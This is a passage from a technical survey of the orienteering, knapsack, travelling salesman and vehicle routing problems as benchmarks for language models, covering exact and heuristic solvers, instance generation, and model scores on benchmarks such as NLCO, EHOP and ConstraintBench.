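Tight limits also favour routes that stay in one region. Travelling to a second region and back uses the same distance however many prizes the route collects there, while one more stop in a region it already visits adds little distance. With a 14 km limit, the best routes all stay on one side of the six-point map.

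The density rule of the knapsack problem applies only partly here. A place should be on the route if its prize is large for the distance it adds, but that distance depends on the other stops, whereas an item's weight is the same whatever else is in the bag. E adds 10 km on its own but only 2 km once F and A are on the route.

### Limits that make the problem easier or harder

When the limit is very short, a program can try all the combinations, because every stop has to lie within half the limit of the depot and few places do. When the limit is very long, the problem is mostly a comparatively easy travelling salesman problem. Once a heuristic finds a tour of all the places within the limit, that tour is proven optimal because it collects every prize.

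When the distance limit is neither very short nor very long, the solver has to choose the places and the route together. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, therefore set the limit at about half the length of an average full tour, so that a route can visit a little more than half of the places. They argue that the number of possible selections is largest when half of the places are chosen. For 100 places, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10, and equally many ways to choose 90, but about 10^29 ways to choose 50. A large count doesn't prove that a problem is hard, as sorting shows. They also argue that finding the route gets harder as more places are selected, which favours longer limits.

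### The instance recipe used in machine learning

Kool and colleagues scatter the depot and the other places at random over a square with sides of length 1. The prize of place i is

p(i) = (1 + ⌊99 · d(i) / d(max)⌋) / 100,

where d(i) is its distance from the depot, d(max) is the distance of the farthest place, and the brackets mean rounding down. The farthest place has a prize of 1, and a place half as far away has a prize of 0.5. On the six-point map, the formula would give A 0.60, C and F 0.80, and B and E 1.00.

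The formula comes from Fischetti and colleagues. It makes prizes grow with distance from the depot, and is meant to create a conflict between collecting large prizes and staying within the distance limit. Places near the depot are worth little, and reaching the valuable ones uses up much of the limit. If all prizes were equal, the nearby places would be worth as much as any others and take less distance to visit.

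The evidence that prizes that grow with distance make instances harder is mixed. Kool and colleagues solved 10,000 instances with 20 places using Gurobi, a commercial solver for integer programs, which took 16 minutes when prizes grew with distance and 7 minutes when they were random. On 100 places, however, growing prizes were no harder than random ones for a simple rule that always goes to the place with the most prize per unit of distance. Its gap was 22.6% with growing prizes, 23.5% with random prizes and 19.7% with equal prizes.

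Their best totals are useful for checking reported scores:

| Places | Limit | Average full tour | Growing prizes | Random prizes | Equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3.84 | 5.39 | 5.85 | 10.57 |
| 50 | 3 | 5.70 | 16.17 | 16.46 | 29.58 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.76 | 33.19 | 33.30 | 59.35 |

The first row gives proven optima, and the other two give the best solutions a heuristic found. When every prize is 1, the total is the number of stops. A route about half as long as the full tour then reaches 59 of 100 places, because it leaves out the places that would add the most distance.

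Ye and colleagues use the same prizes in *ReEvo*, with distance limits of 3, 4, 5, 8 and 12 for 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 places. They credit these limits to Kool and colleagues, who set only those for up to 100 places, but the larger limits follow the same principle. In *DeepACO*, Ye and colleagues report average tour lengths of 16.55 for 500 random places and 23.12 for 1,000, so the limits of 8 and 12 are 48% and 52% of a full tour.

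All instances of a given size have the same distance limit, whatever their layout, so some allow many more stops than others and the best total prize varies. As with the knapsack tests, two papers' averages over a few instances are not comparable unless both papers used the same instances.

### Branch-and-cut

Gilbert Laporte and Silvano Martello published the first exact algorithm in 1990, with bounds from a knapsack relaxation. The six-point map illustrates such a bound. The two shortest edges at every place add up to at least 7 km, and each edge joins two places, so a route with two or more stops uses at least 3.5 km per place, including the depot. A limit of 14 km therefore allows at most four places, and so three prizes. The three largest prizes are 5, 4 and 3, so no route can collect more than 12. This bound is valid but well above the optimum of 9, because it ignores where the places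 are.

Fischetti and colleagues got much closer bounds in 1998 with branch-and-cut, which starts from the relaxation of the full integer program and adds cuts, as Concorde does. Some of the cuts come from the travelling salesman problem, such as the constraints on groups and a version of the comb inequalities. Others adapt the knapsack cuts that forbid any set of items that is too heavy, and instead forbid any set of edges that is too long. For example, D–F, F–C and C–D total 16 km, so a route with a limit of 14 km can use at most two of them.

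One type of cut relies on the best solution found so far. Suppose that solution is D-F-E-A-D, with a total prize of 8. A route that visits only those places can't collect more than 8, so any better route has to visit B or C, and at least two of its edges have to connect B or C to the other places. The solver can add this as a constraint, which excludes some feasible routes, including the one just found, but no better ones.

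Kobeaga and colleagues rebuilt the method with techniques from travelling salesman solvers. Their program works as follows:

1. It finds a good starting route with a heuristic.
2. It solves a relaxation that has all the visit variables but only the edges from each place to its ten nearest neighbours.
3. It looks for violated constraints, using the fastest checks most often and the slowest ones only when the others find nothing.
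4. It checks whether any of the missing edges could improve the relaxation, and adds those that could.
5. If fractions remain, it branches on the edge whose value is closest to one half.
6. After branching, it uses the fractional solution to build new routes, in the hope of finding a better one.

They compared the new code with the code from 1998 on 258 instances made from TSPLIB maps, with a distance limit of half the optimal tour length and a time limit of five hours per run. On the 135 instances with up to 400 places, the old code proved every optimum and the new code proved all but one. On the 123 larger instances, which have up to 7,397 places, the old code proved 30 optima and returned no solution for 51 instances, mostly because it ran out of memory. The new code returned a solution for all 123 and proved 46 optima. The old code also reported one false optimum, which the researchers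 attributed to rounding.

Exact methods for orienteering can therefore solve only much smaller maps than Concorde can for the travelling salesman problem. The kind of prize strongly affects how often they can prove a route is the best. Of the 41 large maps, the new code solved 24 with equal prizes, 10 with random prizes and 12 with prizes that grow with distance. One likely reason is that the total with equal prizes is a whole number of stops, so the solver can finish as soon as its bound is less than one stop above the best route it has found.

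### Heuristics

Tsiligirides built many routes at random and kept the best. At each step, his method scores every unvisited place by the ratio of its prize to its distance from the current place, raised to the fourth power. It then picks the next stop at random from the four highest-scoring places, with probabilities proportional to their scores. From D on the six-point map, it goes to F with probability 73%, B with 12%, C with 9% and A with 6%. If it considers only places from which it can still return within the distance limit, about one route in eight is the optimum, and thirty attempts would find it with a probability of about 98%.

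Lucky results like this are less common on larger maps. Kool and colleagues ran this method without the local search that Tsiligirides added at the end, and kept the best of 1,280 routes for each instance. The average gap was 1.6% on 20 places and 8.1% on 100.

The heuristic of Golden and colleagues uses a route's centre of gravity, the average position of its stops weighted by their prizes. It rebuilds the route by inserting places in order of prize divided by distance from that centre, and repeats this until the route stops changing. It can get stuck in one region. For example, the centre of D-F-E-A-D lies about 1 km from E's and F's side of the map, and rebuilding from there gives the same route, with a prize of 8. *A multifaceted heuristic for the orienteering problem* (Golden, Wang and Liu, 1988) adds randomness and learning to the method, which made it faster and brought it closer to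 the optimum.

Modern heuristics improve complete routes. The strongest in the comparison by Kobeaga and colleagues were their own 2018 genetic algorithm, EA4OP, and a search by Alberto Santini that repeatedly removes part of a route and rebuilds it. EA4OP combines routes from a population and lets them exceed the distance limit for a few rounds. It then shortens each route with Lin-Kernighan search, removes stops until the route fits, and uses the remaining distance to add nearby places. The totals for 50 and 100 places in the table above come from EA4OP.

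On 132 instances with up to 400 places, EA4OP matched the exact code on 59 and Santini's search matched it on 98. On 118 larger instances, the exact code found a better route than EA4OP on 109 and than Santini's search on 105, though it often ran out of time before proving its route optimal. EA4OP was faster on 114 of the 118. In the travelling salesman problem, by contrast, the best tours usually come from local search, and the exact solver only proves them optimal. The orienteering results are from 2021, and newer heuristics may do better.

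In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Orienteering Problems Based on Decomposition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a genetic algorithm chooses which places to visit, and a neural network orders them and returns the length of the route. A fast network is useful because each candidate selection needs its own route. Like hybrid genetic search for vehicle routing, the method keeps some solutions that exceed the distance limit, since they may contain good combinations of places.

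General-purpose software is a poor reference for this problem unless adapted to it. In tests by Kool and colleagues, Gurobi had 30 seconds per instance, and its average gap was 0.05% on 20 places, 16% on 50 and 90% on 100. Google's OR-Tools had a gap of 24% on 20 places after 10 seconds, and it found no feasible route for a few per cent of larger instances.

### Approximation guarantees

An approximation algorithm for orienteering guarantees a certain fraction of the largest possible total prize. Algorithms for the travelling salesman problem don't directly give this guarantee, because they can return tours longer than the shortest one, and an orienteering route even slightly over the limit is infeasible. Dropping a few stops may not shorten the route enough if most of its length comes from reaching a distant group of prizes.

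Avrim Blum, Shuchi Chawla and colleagues solved this difficulty in 2003 for metric distances. They measured a path by its excess, the distance it covers beyond the direct trip between its ends. If an optimal path is divided into three stretches with equal prizes, the stretch with the least excess accounts for at most a third of the total. Going directly to that stretch, following it, and then going directly to the end saves enough distance to make up for an algorithm that finds the stretch only approximately. Their algorithm guaranteed a quarter of the optimal prize. Nikhil Bansal and others raised this to a third in 2004, and Chandra Chekuri, Nitish Korula and Martin Pál to almost a half in 2008.

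For general metric distances, no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. For points in the plane, Ke Chen and Sariel Har-Peled showed in 2006 that such an algorithm exists. On the random instances with 100 places, the simple prize-per-distance rule collects 77% of the best known prize on average, which is more than the guaranteed half, but it can do much worse on other maps.

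## How the four problems differ, and why they are used as tests

The four problems differ in whether the solver must choose an order, a grouping, a selection or a mix of these. The table compares them on the worked examples, the six-point map and the five items in two bags. In the formulas, n is the number of items, or of places excluding the start; m is the number of bags; and k is the number of routes or stops.

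| | Travelling salesman | Vehicle routing | Assignment knapsack | Orienteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | order | grouping and order | selection and grouping | selection and order |
| Candidate answers | n! | sum over k of C(n−1, k−1) · n!/k! | (m + 1)^n | sum over k of n!/(n−k)! |
| Candidates for n = 5 | 120 | 501 | 243 | 326 |
| Of these, feasible | 120 | 261 | 75 | 22 |
| Candidates for n = 10 | 3,628,800 | 58,941,091 | 59,049 | 9,864,101 |
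| What makes an answer infeasible | a city missing or repeated | the same, or an overloaded vehicle | an overfull bag, or an item in two bags | a route over the limit, or a repeated place |
| Local repair | usually easy | easy if vehicles have room to spare | easy to make it fit, harder to fill the bags | easy to make it fit, harder to change region |
| Optimum | 22 km | 26 km | value 20 | prize 9 |
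| Simple rule and its result | nearest neighbour, 26 km | savings method, 26 km | densest item first, 19 | most prize per extra km, 7 |
| Usual reference solver | Concorde or LKH | HGS or LKH-3 | OR-Tools or another integer-program solver | EA4OP |

The counts treat the two directions of a route as different, so the 120 orders for the travelling salesman make only 60 distinct tours. For vehicle routing, there are n! ways to write the customers in one line and C(n−1, k−1) ways to cut the line into k routes. The product is divided by k! because the order of the routes doesn't matter. In the multiple knapsack, each item goes into one of the m bags or stays out. The multidimensional knapsack, which most language-model papers test, has only 2^n candidates.

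Any order of the cities is a feasible travelling salesman tour, but only 7% of the orienteering candidates stay within the 14 km limit. A 90% feasibility rate therefore means different things on different problems, as does a 10% gap.

All four problems have an obvious feasible answer: any order of the cities, one vehicle per customer, empty bags, or a route that never leaves the depot. *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Pham and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the many practical problems that lack one, in which a salesman must reach each city within a set time window. Working out which partial routes can't be completed in time can take almost as much search as finding the best route.

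Small errors are also easy to fix. Suppose a model answers the six-city problem with D-C-B-E-F-D, which is infeasible because it leaves out A. A lies on the straight line from B to E, so inserting it there gives the optimal tour without adding any length. With metric distances, inserting a missing city next to its nearest neighbour never adds more than twice the distance between them. In vehicle routing, the solver can move a customer from an overloaded vehicle to one with room, or start a new route if no vehicle has room.

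In the knapsack and orienteering problems, a solver can make an answer fit by dropping an item or a stop, but improving the answer can require several changes at once. Replacing item e with both b and d raises the greedy packing to 20. To improve the greedy orienteering route through F and A, the solver must replace F with both B and C. Replacing F with only one of them lowers the prize from 7 to 6 or 5, so a local search that makes one exchange at a time and accepts only improvements stops at 7.

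The simple rules fail for different reasons. Nearest neighbour does badly at the end of a tour, when the remaining cities are far apart. In tests by Kool and colleagues, its average gap on random maps was 17% with 20 cities and 25% with 100. Farthest insertion, which repeatedly takes the city farthest from the partial tour and inserts it where it adds the least length, had gaps of 2% and 8%. Both rules fit in a few lines of code, but a model with a 15% gap on 100 cities would beat only nearest neighbour. As the worked examples show, the other three rules make merges they can't undo, waste space in small bags, or commit early to a large prize in the wrong direction.

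### How the set came about

Researchers assembled this set over about eight years, for reasons that had little to do with language models. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) introduced a neural network whose output could point to positions in its input, however long the input was. Earlier networks of this kind chose each output from a list of fixed size. The travelling salesman problem suited the new design because a tour is a sequence of input positions. Vinyals and his colleagues also tested the network on two geometry tasks, finding the outer boundary of a set of points and connecting the points into triangles in a standard way. They drew the points uniformly at random in a unit square. For training, they computed optimal tours of up to 20 cities with Held and Karp's algorithm and used faster approximate methods for larger problems.

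Good training tours take a lot of computation to produce, so Bello and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, in which the network proposes tours and is rewarded for short ones. They tested it on 20, 50 and 100 random cities, sizes that later papers kept, and on a single knapsack to show that the method was flexible. In 2018 Mohammadreza Nazari and colleagues added vehicle routing, generating random problems in the way that most later papers do. *Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (2020) reports that vehicle capacity rose with the number of customers, from 20 units for 10 customers to 40 for 50.

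Kool and colleagues trained one network design, with the same settings, on the travelling salesman problem, vehicle routing, orienteering and a relative of orienteering that penalises skipped places. They chose these problems because specialists traditionally solve each with a different algorithm. They wanted a method that could be adapted to the many practical variants that lack a good heuristic, and said they were not trying to beat Concorde.

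These networks can't give most kinds of infeasible answer, because the surrounding program blocks any step that would break a rule, such as returning to a visited city. A language model that writes out its answer has no such safeguard, so the feasibility rate became important only when researchers gave language models the same problems.

Ye and colleagues added the knapsack problem to the group in 2023 because they wanted *DeepACO* to cover four types of problem: routing, assignment, scheduling and choosing a subset. "Multiple knapsack" was the subset problem among their eight. For each problem, their network replaced the simple measure that guides the artificial ants. That measure is one divided by distance for the travelling salesman and vehicle routing, prize divided by distance for orienteering, and value divided by summed weight for the knapsack.

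When Ye and colleagues turned to language models in *ReEvo*, they kept the travelling salesman, vehicle routing, orienteering and knapsack problems, and compared their results with DeepACO's. As a result, language-model research adopted the uniform random points along with the problems.

Some papers leave out one or more of the four problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ML4CO-Bench-101* covers seven graph problems, including the travelling salesman and vehicle routing but not orienteering or the knapsack. *SimpleEvol* (2026) combines the travelling salesman and vehicle routing problems with a scheduling problem, and *MOSAIC* (2026) combines them with a knapsack problem. There is less evidence about language models on orienteering than on the other three.

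### What makes them convenient

A short program can check an answer to any of these problems in seconds and score it by quality. A tour 3% longer than the optimum scores better than one 30% longer, whereas an answer to an arithmetic question is usually marked only right or wrong.

Researchers disagree about how to use the grades. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, report only the share of optimal answers, because infeasible answers would distort an average gap. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*, report the feasibility rate, the share of optimal answers, and the average of log(1 + gap) over the feasible ones. The logarithm limits the effect of one very bad answer. For gaps of 2%, 2% and 300%, the ordinary average is 101%, while the logarithmic average corresponds to a gap of about 61%.

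Evaluators can also make the instances larger without inventing new questions. Jiang and colleagues use three sizes for each of their 43 problems, with 50 instances at each size. Evaluators can generate new instances after a model's training has ended, so the model can't have memorised their solutions. By contrast, the optimal tours of TSPLIB instances have been public for years.

Strong reference solvers make these tests practical, though their running times differ widely. Kool and colleagues ran Concorde and LKH-3 on the same kind of machine, solving 32 instances at a time. Concorde took 3 minutes to solve 10,000 random maps with 100 cities, while LKH-3 took 13 hours for 10,000 vehicle routing instances of that size.

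### Does a good score only show that the model knows the textbook?

Testing a model on new instances prevents it from recalling the answers, but it can still recall methods such as nearest neighbour and the density rule. Both are standard in textbooks, so they are almost certainly in every large model's training data.

Duchnowski and colleagues tested how much familiar wording helps. They took 150 random instances of each problem, with 4 to 9 cities or 4 to 24 items, and presented each one in its textbook form and in "costumes". One costume for the travelling salesman problem asks for a seating of United Nations delegates around a table that makes the total tension between neighbours as low as possible. They also inverted the problems. The inverted travelling salesman problem asks for the longest tour, but each distance d is replaced by m − d + s, where m is the largest distance and s is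 a small random number, so the same tour is optimal. The table gives the percentage of instances solved optimally, with the costume results averaged over three costumes.

| Model and method | Problem | Textbook | Costume | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | Travelling salesman | 34.7 | 26.4 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | Single knapsack | 22.7 | 20.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o, writing an integer program | Travelling salesman | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |
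| GPT-4o, writing an integer program | Single knapsack | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answer | Travelling salesman | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, direct answer | Single knapsack | 62.7 | 62.4 | 67.3 |

Wording clearly matters for the travelling salesman problem, even when GPT-4o only has to translate the task into an integer program for Gurobi to solve. This suggests that the model often fails to recognise the problem when it is worded in an unfamiliar way. For the knapsack problem, the differences are small and models sometimes do better on the unfamiliar version, so this evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for all four problems. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

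There is similar evidence for models that write rules. When Ye and colleagues hid the name and nature of the problem in *ReEvo*, the average tour through 100 cities got longer, from 8.40 to 8.96. Without the evolutionary search, it went from 8.64 to 9.74. In both cases, the gap to the usual average optimum of 7.76 roughly doubled. But the disguised prompt also withheld useful information, for example by calling the distances "edge attributes", so some of the loss may come from the model not knowing what the numbers meant rather than being unable to recall a known heuristic.

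Small random instances are also weak tests because textbook rules often solve them. Duchnowski and colleagues found that nearest neighbour gave the shortest tour on 31% of their maps, and that taking the densest items first was optimal on 75% of their knapsacks. They then built a second set from instances that these rules fail on. GPT-4o, told to think step by step, dropped from 31% on the first set to 25% on the second for the travelling salesman, and from 48% to 18% for the knapsack. A knapsack score on small random instances therefore means little unless the greedy rule's score is reported with it.

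A model may have recalled its method from a textbook. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a delivery plan, but a researcher who takes the model's score as evidence that it can reason about unfamiliar problems has to rule out recall first.

### Are random maps too easy?

Specialised solvers handle these problems easily. Bello and colleagues found that the solver Concorde took an average of 0.22 seconds on travelling salesman problems with 100 random cities. According to *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018), Concorde also solves every instance with fewer than 1,000 cities in TSPLIB, a library that includes real maps, within a minute, although one with 1,817 cities took it up to 56,834 seconds, or nearly 16 hours.

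This matters mainly when a model can run code, since installing the right program, such as Concorde, may then be enough for a perfect score.

More generally, *Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* points out that uniform random maps are unusually regular. The tour-length formula with the constant 0.7124 is one example. Methods that do well on these maps can do badly on other kinds, or even on random maps of a different size. In *ReEvo*, the neural network POMO had a gap of 4% on 200 random cities and 52% on 1,000.

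The ranking of the best heuristics depends on the layout of the map. EAX, a genetic algorithm that combines edges from two good tours, clearly beat LKH and its variants on maps of real countries in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (2022). *Dancing to the State of the Art?* (2024) describes earlier work in which researchers evolved maps to be easy for one of the two programs and hard for the other. They easily found maps that EAX solved and LKH did not, but EAX still solved the maps evolved to favour LKH, only more slowly.

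*Routing Arena* (2023) found that learned methods for vehicle routing had mostly been tested on the uniform set, with only the most recent ones trying part of CVRPLib's X set. Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo wrote in *Guidelines for the computational testing of machine learning approaches to vehicle routing* (2022) that operations researchers still seldom used these methods. Kool himself said, in ORTEC's *EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition*, that machine-learning researchers often failed to outperform established methods.

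Since then, several groups have widened their tests:

- *FrontierCO* (2025) keeps uniform maps for training but tests on TSPLIB instances with over 1,000 cities, and on synthetic ones with at least 10,000.
- *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design* (2026) uses uniform, clustered, diagonal and barbell-shaped maps.
- *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026) develops rules on 50 places and tests them on 200 and on standard library instances.
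- *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026) develops vehicle routing rules on 500 customers and tests them on new instances from the X set's generator, with up to 2,000.
- In *MOSAIC*, a language model writes generators for instances that separate good heuristics from bad ones, and the instances evolve together with the heuristics.

Library instances bring back the risk of memorised answers, and their reference solutions need to be used carefully. FrontierCO, for example, dropped the route-length limits from eight vehicle routing instances but took its reference solutions from CVRPLib. If those solutions obey the limits, a solver that ignores the limits could score a negative gap without finding a better solution to the original problem.

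Jiang and colleagues avoid the first risk by sampling places at random from a library map, for example 20 out of 200. The sample keeps some of the real layout, and its shortest tour isn't published. Generators like the one for the X set have the same advantage and aren't limited to uniform points.

### Does the score measure arithmetic and copying?

A map with 6 cities has 15 distances, and one with 100 has 4,950. If the prompt gives coordinates instead of distances, the model has to calculate the distances it needs, including the square roots. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, instances range from 190 to 10,022 words. Larger instances therefore make the search harder and also give the model more to read and calculate, so a drop in score could come from either.

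Duchnowski and colleagues read 200 of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts on the travelling salesman, knapsack and graph colouring problems. Of 100 direct attempts, 93 hit the limit on output length before the model settled on an answer. It had tried one candidate after another and rechecked its own steps, so these failures are weak evidence of how good its final answer would have been. In the other 100, the model was supposed to write an integer program. Of these, 41 had extra text after the answer that broke the required format, 32 came from Python errors and 20 from miscopying the instance, often by forgetting or inventing connections in a graph.

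Giving the model a solver removes most of the arithmetic, but the solver also does the searching, which makes it hard to tell what the model contributed. Jiang and colleagues therefore forbid code in their tests. They record how each infeasible answer breaks the rules, such as by skipping a city or overfilling a knapsack. They also vary whether the data come as sentences, a table or a file format, which can reveal models that have trouble with the layout.

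Testing a model's direct answers and its integer programs on the same instances helps to separate the causes of failure. GPT-4o's programs gave the shortest tour on 86% of the textbook instances, while its direct answers did so on 31% to 37%, depending on the prompt. It evidently understood most of the instances it failed to solve directly, so its direct score mainly reflected how well it could search, add and keep track of the cities.

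## Models that answer directly in text

A direct answer is a solution that a language model writes without running code or calling a solver. The model has to calculate distances, track loads and look for improvements in its own text. Jiang and colleagues cite results from 2023 and 2024, including those on *NPHardEval* (2023), an early benchmark with travelling salesman instances, as evidence that models rarely solved such problems then. In their own tests, models from 2025 did much better on small instances.

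### The NLCO benchmark

Jiang and colleagues built their benchmark, NLCO (Natural Language Combinatorial Optimization), by having GPT-5-mini write everyday stories around numerical instances. For each problem, the model proposed 20 stories at a time until 50 had passed two checks. A program discarded stories too similar to earlier ones, and GPT-5-mini checked that the rest kept the same rules and goal. In one vehicle routing story, a post office divides its mail among carriers whose bags hold 100 items each. In another, a school district plans its bus routes.

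The prompts never include the name of the underlying problem. Each one contains a story, the numbers, and the required answer format, such as a list of routes that begin and end at the post office.

NLCO includes the travelling salesman, vehicle routing and orienteering problems, but neither version of the multiple knapsack. It does include a single knapsack and the generalised assignment problem, a relative of the assignment knapsack in which every task must be assigned to one of several agents with limited capacity, at the lowest total cost.

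The routing instances have 5 to 10 places in the small set, 11 to 15 in the medium set and 16 to 25 in the large set, including any depot. The knapsack instances have 5 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30 items respectively. Jiang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2025. They ran three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model writes out long working before its answer, so there are 16 sets of scores. The table gives six of these sets, averaged over all 43 problems. Tokens are the word fragments models write in.

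| Model (2025) | Feasible, small | Feasible, large | Optimal, small | Optimal, large | Tokens, small | Tokens, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 98.8% | 95.4% | 91.6% | 60.9% | 16,993 | 27,700 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 98.9% | 95.5% | 90.9% | 57.2% | 6,573 | 16,646 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 98.7% | 93.2% | 89.0% | 53.0% | 10,755 | 20,590 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 98.7% | 92.9% | 88.2% | 54.1% | 9,262 | 19,403 |
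| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 93.4% | 78.5% | 72.1% | 31.1% | 2,613 | 4,019 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.8% | 52.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 1,471 | 2,009 |

The four reasoning models in the table score 3 to 6 points lower on feasibility on the large set than on the small set, but 31 to 36 points lower on optimality, although they write up to two and a half times as much. Their feasible answers also get worse. Gemini 3 Flash's typical gap, converted back from the logarithmic average, grows from 0.7% to about 9%, and GPT-5.1's grows from 0.6% to about 19%. When the models wrote code for Gurobi instead, the best score on the large set was 83.8%.

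Jiang and colleagues also counted how many instances each model had solved within a given number of tokens. The number of feasible solutions rises quickly with the token budget and then levels off, while the number of optimal solutions rises more slowly and levels off much lower. One likely reason is that a model can check a finished route against the rules in a few lines, but has no clear point at which to stop searching for a shorter one.

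Sampling several answers and keeping the best one also helped. Jiang and colleagues sampled up to eight answers per instance from four models without a reasoning mode. Feasibility and optimality both rose, mostly with the first few extra answers. However, total token use grows in proportion to the number of answers, and a program has to pick out the best one.

### Scores on the individual problems

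These are averages over all 16 sets of scores, including the weak models, so the best models do better:

| Problem | Feasible (small / medium / large) | Optimal (small / medium / large) | Tokens, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 97% / 93% / 91% | 21% / 16% / 5% | 12.8 / 15.3 / 14.0 |
| Vehicle routing | 96% / 94% / 85% | 42% / 9% / 2% | 11.2 / 12.1 / 11.9 |
| Orienteering | 89% / 85% / 83% | 76% / 52% / 40% | 10.6 / 13.5 / 15.1 |
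| Single knapsack | 96% / 92% / 83% | 85% / 68% / 52% | 6.6 / 11.4 / 14.5 |
| Generalised assignment | 96% / 92% / 77% | 84% / 66% / 37% | 4.4 / 6.6 / 10.5 |

With 16 to 25 places, a typical routing answer is valid but not the shortest. On the travelling salesman and vehicle routing problems, models wrote slightly less on the large set than on the medium one, so they did not search longer on the harder instances. On the knapsack problem, they wrote more than twice as much on the large set as on the small one, but optimality still fell by 33 points.

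The travelling salesman score on the small set is suspiciously low. The average of 16 sets of scores that include strong reasoning models should be higher than 21% on maps of 5 to 10 cities, since nearest neighbour found the shortest tour on 31% of the maps with 4 to 9 cities that Duchnowski and colleagues generated. Jiang and colleagues explain the low score by saying that a valid tour is much easier to produce than the best one, but a mismatch between the reference and the checker could also cause it. They took their reference tours from LKH-3, which by default rounds the distances on TSPLIB maps to whole numbers. If their checker used exact distances, it would reject many optimal tours.

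The orienteering scores are also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues describe maps 100 units wide with distance limits of 5 to 30 units. Even a 30-unit route that returns to the depot can only reach places within 15 units of it. If 24 places were spread evenly over the map, fewer than two would be that close on average. Such instances would be almost trivial, but the models' modest scores suggest that the actual instances were not.

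Jiang and colleagues grouped the 43 problems by type of answer. Across the three sizes, GPT-5.1 found the optimum on 94% of instances whose answer is a set, such as the fewest fire stations that cover every street. It found the optimum on 75% of instances with whole-number or yes-or-no variables, which include the knapsack, and on 58% of those with routes or networks. At least 97% of its answers were feasible in each group.

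Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency, since the parts of a route must all fit together, while a model can judge the elements of a set more or less one at a time. Simple rules may be another reason, at least for the knapsack. The density rule solved most of the random knapsacks that Duchnowski and colleagues tested, so a model that applies it correctly gets a high score without any search, whereas no equally simple rule does as well on tours.

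### Additional rules

Real delivery plans usually have more rules than a capacity limit. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested direct answers to 200 business scenarios, 20 for each of ten kinds of problem, including vehicle routing in which customers also have delivery time windows. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the researchers kept only those for which Gurobi proved an optimum. The tested models, released between April 2025 and February 2026, answered each task once, with up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every constraint.

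| Model | Feasible, all tasks | Optimal, all tasks | Feasible, vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% | 10% |

None of the 50 feasible vehicle routing answers came within 0.1% of the optimum, which was the threshold for counting as optimal. Three came within 1% and 20 within 5%, and the median gap was 9.85%.

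Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility is the main obstacle for these models, whereas in NLCO the best models nearly always gave feasible solutions. The additional rules probably explain much of the difference. In NLCO, average feasibility on the travelling salesman problem was 97% on the small set and 91% on the large one, but 72% and 19% on the version with time windows.

The vehicle routing column is based on only 20 tasks per model. Three models scored 65% or more, and the other three scored exactly 10%. It seems likely that the three low-scoring models consistently misread the time windows or the answer format. Broken time windows were the most common violation in these tasks. General ability does not explain the split, since the older and smaller o4-mini is in the higher-scoring group.

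### Wording

EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems), a dataset by Duchnowski and colleagues, presents the same instances in the textbook, costume and inverted versions described in the previous section. One knapsack costume is about which sights to visit in Paris in a fixed number of hours, and another is about which customers to serve with limited lemonade. In the inverted knapsack, the model must choose the items with the lowest total value that weigh at least a given amount. The correct choice is the set of items the original solution leaves behind, so both versions are equally hard.

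Duchnowski and colleagues tested direct answers with three prompts: one gave a solved example, one told the model to think step by step, and one gave an example with the working written out. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 from 2024 and Qwen3-32B from 2025. On the travelling salesman problem, costumes lowered the share of optimal answers by 2 to 15 points and inversion lowered it by 9 to 24 points, depending on the model and the prompt. On the knapsack problem, costumes lowered it by only 2 to 6 points.

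Working step by step helped with packing but not with routing. It raised GPT-4o's score on textbook knapsacks from 22.7% to 48.0%, but its travelling salesman score fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. The density rule takes one division per item and a running total, which are easy to write out, whereas comparing tours takes a new sum for each tour. But the best direct knapsack score among the three models was only 50.0%, compared with 75.3% for the density rule.

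DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, both from 2025, did not do consistently worse on the unfamiliar versions than on the textbook wording, but in some cases they scored more than 20 points lower.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) is a newer experiment that varies both the wording and the difficulty. It pairs 12 NP-complete problems with close relatives that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One pair is colouring a network with three colours and colouring it with two. Another is finding the minimum-weight network that connects some of the points and finding the one that connects all of them, which is easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro then repeatedly rewrote the problem statements, without changing the answers, until a panel of four other models failed on them.

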